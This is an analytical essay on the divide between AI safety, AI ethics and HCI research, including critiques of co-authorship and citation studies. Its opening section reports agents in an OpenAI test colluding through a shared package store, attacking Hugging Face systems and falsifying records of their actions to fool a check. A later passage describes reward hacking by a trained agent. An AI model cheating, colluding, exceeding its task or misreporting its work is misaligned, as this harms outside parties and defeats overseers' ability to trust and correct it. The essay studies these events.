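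According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and each AI agent was meant to work alone. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it to divide up work and press one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

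About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* mentions one agent that refused to take part because it saw the activity as malicious. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions, although the cases METR noticed were small trials. The agents wanted to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

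The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and exploited one other outside service, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. Hugging Face employed Mitchell as an ethics specialist when she criticised the pause letter.

The word "speculative" is still fair for only part of the alignment community's fear. The community had predicted that systems would pursue goals their developers did not intend, escape confinement, hide what they were doing, and be hard to monitor. All of that happened, but the predicted catastrophe did not. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack faded as their runs ended and Hugging Face shut them out. A few weeks earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks,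 but knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which one had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack fits that pattern. Extinction is still a forecast, and it would require agents to go from cheating on a task to seeking lasting control.

METR investigated seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well the company's safeguards worked. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. It took no payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep sharing such information affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to be as independent as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examined the Uber and Tesla crashes.

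The incident also supports what "Stochastic Parrots" said about people and corporations. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared store that did not keep them apart, and it failed to notice the attack for days. Somebody had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Leveson and Turner described a similar pattern in the Therac-25 accidents. But corporate negligence cannot explain why hundreds of agents went ahead after recognising that the attack was wrong. Explaining that requires asking, as the alignment community does, what the agents' training had taught them to pursue.

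### Three attempts to end the quarrel

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson tried to end the dispute by changing the methods of AI safety. Their editorial called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes this approach as placing the risks of a technical system within the social systems around it. The Hugging Face case suits that approach well, although better isolation between the agents, an ordinary technical repair, might have prevented the attack. The editorial does not settle how to divide a budget between people who study institutions and people who study models, and many alignment researchers will read the word "only" as expanding the field at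 their expense.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead define AI safety as all work to prevent harm from AI. Their main argument is that the harms are continuous. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields. They want shared venues, and they want laboratories to stop keeping "ethics" and "safety" teams apart. They respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention by arguing that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

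But the alternatives are hard to compare. Suppose one project will certainly spare 50 people a wrongful arrest, while another lowers the probability of human extinction by somewhere between zero and one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second saves between zero and 8,000 lives in expectation, and the two camps disagree about where in that range it falls. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will not do better in such comparisons, but that is what the camps dispute. Their definition also omits much of what responsible-AI researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power, legitimacy, and justice for people AI has already harmed are not mainly about reducing harm. For example, a welfare agency could adopt an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than its staff without the agreement of anyone affected.

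*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the division between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" a false binary and suggests ways for individuals to avoid feeding an us-against-them conflict. People like Nelson and Hadfield-Menell are evidence for this view, since they don't fit neatly into either camp. Grunewald also knows of people who work on both kinds of harm, yet still sees two distinct clusters. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a few people can hold views from each side while most researchers never work with anyone from the other. Courtesy between individuals would do little to reduce that separation. Signatures on open letters can't show how common it is either, because signing a statement takes far less time than writing a paper together.

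## A co-authorship study of 6,442 papers

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University tried to measure how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Their December 2025 study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reports that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields, and that a small elite supplies most of the connections between them. The data show some separation, but both findings overstate it, and the study leaves out HCI.

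### How the study labels papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues are general AI conferences, five cover language processing, and the others are FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept any paper that matched at least one. They then used a language model to classify whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, based on its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The yearly number of papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

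Keywords alone would have misclassified too many papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, described in an appendix, the keyword lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56% respectively. The language model was much more accurate. Two people reviewed 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

But the model only decided which papers to keep. To sort them into fields, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords and gave each paper the score

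*safety matches* / (*safety matches* + *ethics matches*).

A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The study scored authors in the same way, by combining the results for all their papers.

The keyword lists divide safety from ethics oddly in some places. "Human feedback" is a safety keyword and "human-in-the-loop" is an ethics keyword, so two abstracts about people checking an AI system's work could be assigned to different fields because their writers chose different phrases. "AI transparency" counts towards safety, although the T in FAccT stands for transparency and the instructions to the language model put transparency under ethics. Because these labels sort people by vocabulary, they partly create the separation that the study then measures. Gyevnár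 and Kasirzadeh instead labelled their 3,550 papers by conference and laboratory, and found that the two fields' texts were growing more alike.

### Homophily and its chance value

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

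Suppose ten researchers, six in safety and four in ethics, have 20 links among them, and 15 of the links join two people from the same field. Homophily is 15/20, or 75%. To see what chance would give, count the possible pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, of which 15 are safety pairs and 6 are ethics pairs. If a person's field made no difference to their choice of co-authors, the expected homophily would be

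(15 + 6) / 45 ≈ 47%.

The observed 75% is well above that. But if nine of the ten people worked in safety, 36 of the 45 possible pairs would match, so chance alone would give 80%.

For this reason, *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) calls the plain percentage unreliable for comparing networks whose groups differ in size. For example, *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that close to 20% of 5,670 faculty members in American computer science departments were women. If these faculty members ignored gender when choosing co-authors, about 68% of links would still join two people of the same gender (0.8² + 0.2²).

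A common correction comes from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*. If *h* is the observed homophily and *c* is the value expected by chance, then

*r* = (*h* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The result is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when the groups are completely separate.

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% in the network of authors and 71.2% in a network of papers, where any two papers that share an author are linked. To rule out chance, they compared the author network with two kinds of random network. One kind had the same links but randomly assigned labels, and the other had the same number of links for each author but randomly chosen co-authors. The real author network was more homophilous than at least 99% of the random networks of each kind.

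They do not report the average homophily of those random networks. Their percentages for each field imply that chance would give about 51% among authors and 52% among papers, so *r* is about 0.66 for authors and 0.40 for papers. Both values are well above zero, and the gap between them is wider than the gap between 83.1% and 71.2%.

### What happened to the mixed authors

The 83.1% is hard to reconcile with the study's count of mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller classify 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51%, as mixed. But they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which would leave the mixed half with very few links.

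Leaving out the mixed authors cannot explain the figure, because a network of pure authors alone would have a homophily of 100%. Every paper in the collection contains at least one keyword, and a joint paper's keywords count towards both authors' scores, so a pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author.

The published percentages suggest what did happen. According to the study, 73.5% of the links that involve a safety author lead to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2%. Suppose there are only two groups and 100 links run between them. Those percentages then require about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and

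(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%,

which is the reported total. The same calculation reproduces the 71.2% for papers. So Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps the one that supplied more of the author's keywords. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains this step, but they have published their code and data, so someone could check. If this is right, many of the "exclusively focused" authors are people whose papers contain keywords from both lists.

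The 51% is also an unreliable count of people who work in both fields. An author counts as mixed if even one of their abstracts contains one keyword from the other list. About 9.5% of papers are mixed, so a safety researcher with five papers would have roughly a 39% chance of at least one mixed paper, even if none was about ethics. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed.

### Labels and links from the same papers

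A more serious problem is that the same papers determine both an author's label and their links to other authors. For example, two researchers might each write three papers, two of them together, and toss a coin to choose each paper's field. Each researcher is labeled with the field in which they wrote most. Half the time, the two joint papers are in the same field, so both researchers get that label. Otherwise, each researcher's third paper determines their label, and the labels match half the time. The researchers therefore get the same label 75% of the time, although neither considers a colleague's field.

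Shuffling the labels among authors does not reveal this effect, because it separates each author's label from the papers that produced it. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers, work out every author's label again and then measure homophily. Roytburg and Miller do not report such a test. Most researchers probably do stick to one field and work with others who do the same, but an unknown part of the gap between 51% and 83.1% comes from the method.

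The network of papers avoids this problem because each paper gets its label from its own text, so 71.2% is the more trustworthy figure. But two papers are linked when the same person worked on both, so the figure mostly measures how often people stay with one subject. Prolific authors also have a large effect on it, because someone with 30 papers creates 435 links. Only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper. More than half lead to ethics papers, which is hard to reconcile with the "deeply insular structure" described in the abstract.

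Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but have never written together are two steps apart. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the route between the fields is "structurally impeded".

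The appendix gives the same measure within each field, which makes the division between the fields look weaker. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs are connected, but only 15.0% of ethics pairs are. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. Ethics researchers in this collection are thinly connected to one another as well as to safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

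The 21.5% may also be the wrong comparison. Shuffling labels among the pure authors alone would give the average over all their pairs, about 18.6%. The 21.5% probably includes mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links. Against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6. Some shortfall is inevitable if the pairs consist of pure authors, because they can't be one step apart under the scoring rule.

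### Do 5% of papers hold the fields together?

The study's other main claim is that "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But the table behind this claim covers authors, and the study contains no such figure for papers. The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* as published in July 2026 still uses the "papers" wording.

For the table, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then calculated how many of these chains pass through the best-connected authors. They repeated the calculation in both kinds of random network, and again after removing leading authors.

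| Safety–ethics shortest paths that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| the top 5%, after removal of 200 leading authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the paths. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. The 1.7-percentage-point difference is statistically significant but tiny. Rewiring the co-authorship links lowers the figure to 77.0%, but this mainly shows that real co-authorship is less random than the rewired version. The result would be much the same in a field with no internal dispute.

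This kind of concentration is common in science. *Who is the best connected scientist?*, an analysis of co-authorship networks, found that on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists run through a single collaborator. A student who has written with one famous professor reaches almost everybody through that professor. Similarly, a well-known safety researcher can be on thousands of paths to ethics authors without having written with any of them, so a high share of paths does not mean that someone directly links the two fields.

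Roytburg and Miller add that the connections are fragile and decay far faster than in the random networks when the leading authors are removed, but their own results show a smaller decline in the real network. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5%'s share of paths fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels and by 59 with rewired links.

The homophily results are better evidence for bridge authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the network, homophily among the remaining authors rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. The best-connected people therefore co-author across fields more than others do. This may simply be because they have more students and more money for joint projects. Barnes and colleagues found that in American computer science generally, faculty at top-ranked departments tend to be at the core of the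 co-authorship network.

A smaller map shows a similar pattern within safety research alone. A group of social-science doctoral students collected by hand 200 safety papers published from 2015 to 2025, using reading lists, LessWrong and the publications of prominent researchers. They then posted a draft of the co-authorship network for safety researchers to check. Over 95% of its 1,815 authors belong to one connected group. Fewer than 10% have more than one affiliation, but they are heavily overrepresented among the authors who lie on the largest number of shortest paths between others, whatever cut-off is used. Many of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central in the network.

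Readers of the draft objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are. The same reader estimated that adding the programmes' papers would roughly double the collection. The students agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be a useful check. Still, a network with no ethics researchers also depends on a few well-placed people, so such dependence is poor evidence of a split between safety and ethics.

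### The missing HCI researchers

None of the twelve venues is an HCI conference. A researcher who publishes only at CHI, CSCW or IUI does not appear in the network, even if they have worked with many alignment researchers. HCI researchers who also publish at FAccT or AIES do appear, but the study uses keywords to classify them under safety, ethics or both. The keyword lists in the appendix include neither "over-reliance" nor "usability". The study therefore can't show whether HCI or ethics is closer to alignment.

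The study also captures only part of the alignment community. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed and because researchers often submit them to conferences later, so the same paper could be counted twice. These reasons are sensible, but much alignment work appears only as preprints or forum posts. Roytburg and Miller also instructed the language model to count as safety any new method for making a language model less likely to produce harmful content. Many people who work on such methods have no connection to the community that grew up around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A large part of the "safety" side may therefore be machine-learning researchers who would not see themselves as part of the 2023 disputes.

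### Recommendations for joint work

Roytburg and Miller believe that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. They therefore want benchmarks that test both fields' concerns at once, for example by requiring a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards) while treating groups of people fairly. They propose conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that would require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest exchanging methods. Auditors looking for bias could use safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal workings, and safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help shape it, to decide which human values their oversight should protect.

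The proposal to require joint papers would lower homophily, but co-authorship would then stop being good evidence that people wanted to work together, an example of Goodhart's law. A technical team could satisfy the rule by adding a sociologist's name to a finished paper. Collaboration would be harder to fake if joint projects were funded from the start. Barnes and colleagues suggest fellowships of this kind for a different purpose, to connect researchers on the edge of computer science with groups at leading institutions. In their simulations, a single new link made a doctoral student more central and improved the predicted rank of the department that would hire them, but the simulations could not show whether the new partners would learn from each other.

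An exchange of methods would be stronger evidence of integration, but it is harder to detect in a co-authorship study. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their networks record direct collaboration but not influence through reading and citation. An alignment researcher who changed an experiment after reading CHI papers on over-reliance would look as isolated in these networks as one who had never heard of CHI.

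## What the communities cite and what they write about

Citations can show some of the influence that co-authorship misses. HCI researchers have counted citations to and from HCI papers, but nobody seems to have counted citations between HCI and alignment. For safety and ethics, the best evidence comes from comparing the subjects of several thousand papers.

### Who cites HCI papers

In *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (2024), Xiang Chen, an HCI researcher at UCLA, measured how much attention HCI research gets from other fields. In January 2023, Chen used a bibliographic database to collect citations to papers published between 2010 and 2020 at CHI, CSCW and UIST, a conference on interface technology. Chen counted a citation as inside HCI if the citing paper appeared in one of 43 core HCI venues, and as outside otherwise.

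The ratio of outside to inside citations fell for all three conferences, so newer papers got a smaller share of their citations from other fields. Other fields have had more time to discover older papers, so Chen repeated the count using only citations from the first five years after publication. The ratio still fell, as it did when Chen sorted the citations by the year they were made.

Chen's list of venues is incomplete. It omits many HCI workshops, for example, so some citations counted as outside the field come from HCI, and the true ratios are probably even lower. The growth of HCI is a more serious problem for the conclusion. If one year's papers attract 500 citations from inside the field and 500 from outside, and a later year's papers attract 1,200 and 600, the ratio halves even though other fields cite HCI more. Chen acknowledges this possibility, and also that HCI venues may have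 become more interdisciplinary.

A change in CHI's rules makes the growth explanation more plausible. *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2025) reports that CHI counted references towards a paper's page limit through 2015. The average paper had 28.8 references that year and 88.6 in 2024. In Chen's five-year comparison, papers from 2010 collected their citations before the change, and papers from 2017 collected theirs after it, when CHI authors were citing roughly two to three times as many works. Some of those extra references must have gone to other HCI papers. Unless reference lists in other fields grew as quickly, part of the decline may come from the rule change. Chen's published data could be used to test this.

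Even if measured perfectly, this ratio would show little about alignment, because citations from an alignment preprint, a FAccT paper and a medical journal would all count as outside citations. The data also end two months after ChatGPT's release.

Academic citations don't capture all of HCI's influence. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that US patents cite 20.1% of the papers from four leading HCI conferences, compared with 11% for leading venues in language processing. But the citations came an average of 10.5 years after the papers, and they were more often to work on input and interaction techniques than to theory and social research. If an AI company rewrote its chatbot's warnings after reading a study of over-reliance, patent data would probably not record it.

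### What CHI papers cite

In *Keeping Score*, Oppenlaender and Hosio (2025) ranked the works that 11,542 CHI papers cited most between 1981 and 2024. Half of the top 30 appeared at CHI itself, and more than half contribute a research method. The most cited work, with 770 citations, is Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's 2006 guide to finding themes in interviews and other qualitative data. About one in six CHI papers in 2024 cited it.

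Only one of the 30 most-cited works is about AI, a set of guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues presented at CHI in 2019, and none is about alignment. The work in thirtieth place had 75 citations, so no alignment paper, including *Concrete Problems*, can have received more than that from CHI over those years. This is a harsh test for alignment research, because the ranking favours works that almost any study can use, such as a method for analysing interviews, and few CHI authors had a reason to cite alignment research before chatbots became common.

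CHI papers now cite more preprints, a format alignment researchers also use. Oppenlaender found that the average CHI paper cited 0.03 arXiv preprints in 2015 and 4.24 in 2024, about 5% of its references. Oppenlaender did not sort the preprints by subject, and many probably describe language models that CHI researchers used in their studies.

### The missing count of citations between HCI and alignment

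Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* studies co-authorship, although *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes it as a study of citation patterns. A researcher who wanted to count citations directly could start with a collection like that of *Position* (2024), a review of two-way alignment between people and AI, which gathered 34,190 papers, mostly from HCI, language-processing and machine-learning venues.

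The closest existing measurement covers research on explaining computer systems to people. In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped 12,412 papers that cited 289 core works and found that HCI and machine-learning researchers had been working on the subject in relative isolation.

A few reference lists can illustrate the relationship between HCI and alignment, though they cannot measure it. *Concrete Problems* cites nothing by Horvitz, Shneiderman or Leveson. *HCC Is All You Need* (2024) cites a survey of AI alignment and a research agenda on learning rewards from people, alongside HCI research with marginalised groups. Its subtitle describes alignment, "the sensible kind anyway", as human-centered computing (HCC). Gieryn would call this expansion, because the paper cites alignment research while trying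 to absorb the field into HCC.

In the blog post *who understands alignment anyway*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who signs only with a first name, writes that alignment researchers have little incentive to pay attention to HCI in return. They may need advice on how to collect preferences from human raters, but they can work much of that out themselves, and Jessica suspects that psychophysics or decision science would often help them more than HCI. HCI can instead challenge the objective itself, which Jessica compares to a statistician being hired to improve an analysis and saying that the wrong data were collected. Few people in a fast-moving field welcome that kind of help. Many HCI researchers, meanwhile, "stew about wheels being reinvented". Jessica advises them to learn machine learning well enough to publish at its conferences.

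A commenter on the post replied that, to a typical alignment researcher, the user interface is only one of many places where an advanced system could fail. The commenter did not see how a better interface would help if a system had a hidden goal and could manipulate people. This is a good reason for alignment researchers to work on other problems too, but a weaker reason to ignore HCI, because a system has to interact with people to manipulate them, and HCI researchers study how people respond. Jessica answered that HCI had grown far beyond the on-screen interface.

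### A review of 383 safety papers

Researchers have studied what safety papers are about more thoroughly than what they cite. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected by citations to 11 influential works. They excluded any paper that did not state a need for safe AI.

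The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples in a classifier's training data. The next largest groups covered poor monitoring of AI systems and mistakes in specifying what a system should do. The smallest of the eight groups, on "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

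Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making machines reliable. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who have other reasons to work on safety, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. They do not want to stop research on existential risk.

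The review's evidence supports the claim that a large literature on safe AI has nothing to do with extinction. It can't show how much the alignment community cares about extinction, because the review left out forum posts and most preprints. A search for "robust" also finds many specialists in noisy data, and an alignment researcher could fairly object that they would outnumber almost any other group.

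### Distinctive words and separate risks

For their larger study, published in March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expanded the original set of 383 papers by adding 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers. They compared these with 833 papers from AIES and 937 from FAccT, using only titles and abstracts.

To find each field's distinctive words, they compared how often a word occurs in the two collections. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score is

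log [ *P*(word | ethics) / *P*(word | safety) ].

If "recourse" made up 20 of every 100,000 words in ethics abstracts and 1 of every 100,000 in safety abstracts, its score would be the natural log of 20, or about 3. Words equally common in both have a score of 0, and words more common in safety abstracts have negative scores.

The ethics papers more often use words about injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition, fairness, participatory methods and recourse (a person's means of challenging a decision). Safety papers more often use words about catastrophic risks, software bugs, adversarial attacks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They also have more terms for particular techniques, such as "sparse autoencoders", which researchers use to find concepts inside a neural network.

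Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then drew up lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and one of them gave each paper up to three labels. The risks that appeared almost only in ethics papers included software that manages workers, environmental inequity, data collection without consent, and the gap between how fair a system is and how fair it seems. Those that appeared almost only in safety papers included AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly, secret cooperation between AI agents, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. Because only one person labelled the papers, there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

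This scheme divides HCI's concerns between ethics and safety. "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" is a category of ethics risk that includes trusting an AI system too much or too little, while sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, is a safety risk. In the clinic example, the chatbot telling the woman what she wanted to hear would be a safety problem, and her believing it would be an ethics problem. Safety researchers do study how people and AI work together, but they often describe it as a "multi-agent system" in which some of the agents are human. An HCI researcher who searched for "human-AI interaction" could easily miss their papers.

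### Seven shared kinds of risk

The same person labelled every paper again, this time choosing from both lists. This showed which ethics papers dealt with risks from the safety list, and which safety papers dealt with risks from the ethics list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually with different aims.

| Shared risk | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
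|---|---|---|
| Systems that people cannot interpret | Explanations that people can use | Understanding and controlling a model's inner workings |
| Wrongly specified requirements | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and bias that emerges in use | Poor understanding of how a system works or should work |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
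| Inadequate governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability from design to use |
| Lack of openness about data | Where data came from, including illegal or abusive material | Effects of data on what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Changes in the data a system meets | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and poisoned training data |

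These differences in emphasis can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives wrong advice to 5% of patients in every group, and a second clinic then adopts it. There it fails 4% of the majority, who make up 80% of patients, and 14% of a minority who make up the rest. The overall error rate is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%.

Someone who monitors performance sees errors rise by one percentage point and may decide that the chatbot still works well after the move, while someone who monitors fairness sees a new gap of ten points. Both are studying a change in the data, in the table's terms, and either could use the other's test without adopting the other's view of AI.

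### Are the two fields converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the abstracts are. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors,

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year has increased over time. When they compared each field's papers with the average of the other field's whole collection, they found that safety papers had moved towards ethics, rather than ethics papers towards safety.

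They warn that AI writing tools may have inflated the recent increase by making scientific prose more uniform. This would not obviously move one field more than the other, though it might if safety researchers used the tools more. The choice of papers could also explain the result. The 2025 review's search ended in November 2023, so all later safety papers come from the chosen organisations and researchers, including policy institutes such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. If policy papers make up more of the safety collection in later years, the collection will drift towards ethics even if no researcher has changed subject. Comparing papers from the same laboratories over time would help settle this.

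Even if the two fields really were converging on the same subjects, that would not mean that researchers in one had learned from the other, because two researchers can write similar abstracts about the same chatbot without having read each other's work.

### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use their findings to argue for one of four responses to the tension between safety and ethics. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. This criticism can be useful when it exposes whose evidence counts and who gets to decide what "real" safety work is. It does harm when people invent bad motives for their opponents or call their research problems trivial, and it can drive away newcomers who hold mixed views. The "Stochastic Parrots" team took a milder approach in replying to the 2023 pause letter, attacking its framing but endorsing some of its recommendations.

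Disengagement means declining to discuss the disagreement, often with the excuse that everyone should get on with the technical work. This avoids quarrels but leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the belief that ethics researchers care only about fair algorithms. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides may go beyond holding parallel panels and divide the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both can then go unnoticed. Each side may also rediscover the other's ideas without citing them, as HCI researchers already accuse alignment researchers of doing.

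Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which both sides state what they cannot agree on and cooperate on the rest. They suggest organised debates, joint attempts to make a model misbehave, and evaluations that both fields design. For the clinic, such an evaluation might test whether training the chatbot to admit uncertainty protects women as well as it protects men.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limit their argument to shared problems and leave the differences between communities and worldviews to other researchers. They expect work on shared problems to bring the communities together in time, but their findings give some reason to doubt this. Safety and ethics researchers already study seven kinds of risk in common, yet most still seem to write papers within their own field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that identifying overlaps is not enough, and ask whether joint doctoral programmes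 or shared standards for peer review would help. They also accept that confrontation may work better than bridging where a compromise would weaken regulation or help a company look more responsible than it is.

They assigned every paper to either safety or ethics, so their collection is poorly suited to finding out which approach works. They were also unsure how Lazar and Nelson's proposed "sociotechnical AI safety" differed in practice from existing safety research, so they set it aside.

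## Learning from human feedback and the proposal of two-way alignment

Learning from human feedback is a good case for studying what happens to a method when one community takes it from another, which counts of papers and citations can't show. In this method, a person watches what a learning system does and judges it, and the system changes in response. HCI researchers were studying this by 2003. Alignment researchers later developed it into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots.

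### Interactive machine learning

*Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a tool that let non-experts build image classifiers. A user painted over a few pixels to mark them as, for example, skin or background. Crayons trained a classifier on those pixels and showed how it labeled the whole image, and the user then painted over the mistakes to correct them. Knox's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce an example in which the first classifier mistook much of a hand for background and two rounds of correction mostly fixed the problem. Fails and Olsen noted that conventional researchers considered training time largely unimportant as long as it didn't take too many days, whereas Crayons had to train quickly because its user was waiting.

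In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) reviewed a decade of work on interactive machine learning and argued that researchers cannot study these systems apart from their users. Most users of Crayons, a tool for training image classifiers, said they concentrated on the parts of the picture that the classifier had got wrong, so the system's output changed what people taught it.

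Brad Knox, who co-wrote the review, had worked with Peter Stone on TAMER, a 2009 method for training an agent with a person's praise and criticism. TAMER learns to predict the person's ratings and uses the predictions as a reward. Knox and Stone later confirmed an earlier finding that people give more praise than criticism, and found that this can keep an agent from learning the task. In one experiment, people taught a simulated frog to reach water. Suppose a trainer gives an average of +1 per hop, even while the frog wanders, and +5 for the hop that reaches the water and ends the lesson. A frog that arrives in three hops collects 7 points, while one that wanders for 20 hops collects 20. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore avoid the water. Knox and Stone found the cause of this reward hacking by studying the trainers.

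Other experiments contradicted designers' assumptions about people. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked users to train a simulated robot to bake a cake by rating what it had just done. Users also gave positive ratings to objects they wanted it to pick up next, such as an empty bowl, although the instructions said they could not tell it which action to take. The robot learned significantly better once its designers treated these ratings as guidance. Maya Cakmak and colleagues found that a robot's constant questions annoyed people, some of whom said they would "turn their brain off". A robot that asked only some of the time learned just as fast, and people preferred it.

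Users also changed their minds about what they wanted. Music students who used a program called Wekinator to turn gestures into sounds sometimes adjusted their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist training it discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

Most of these studies looked at people teaching a system for their own use. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that constant questioning had worked well where researchers paid people to supply labels, so their objection, under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles," applies less strongly to the paid rating work that came next.

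### From clips of robots to chatbot answers

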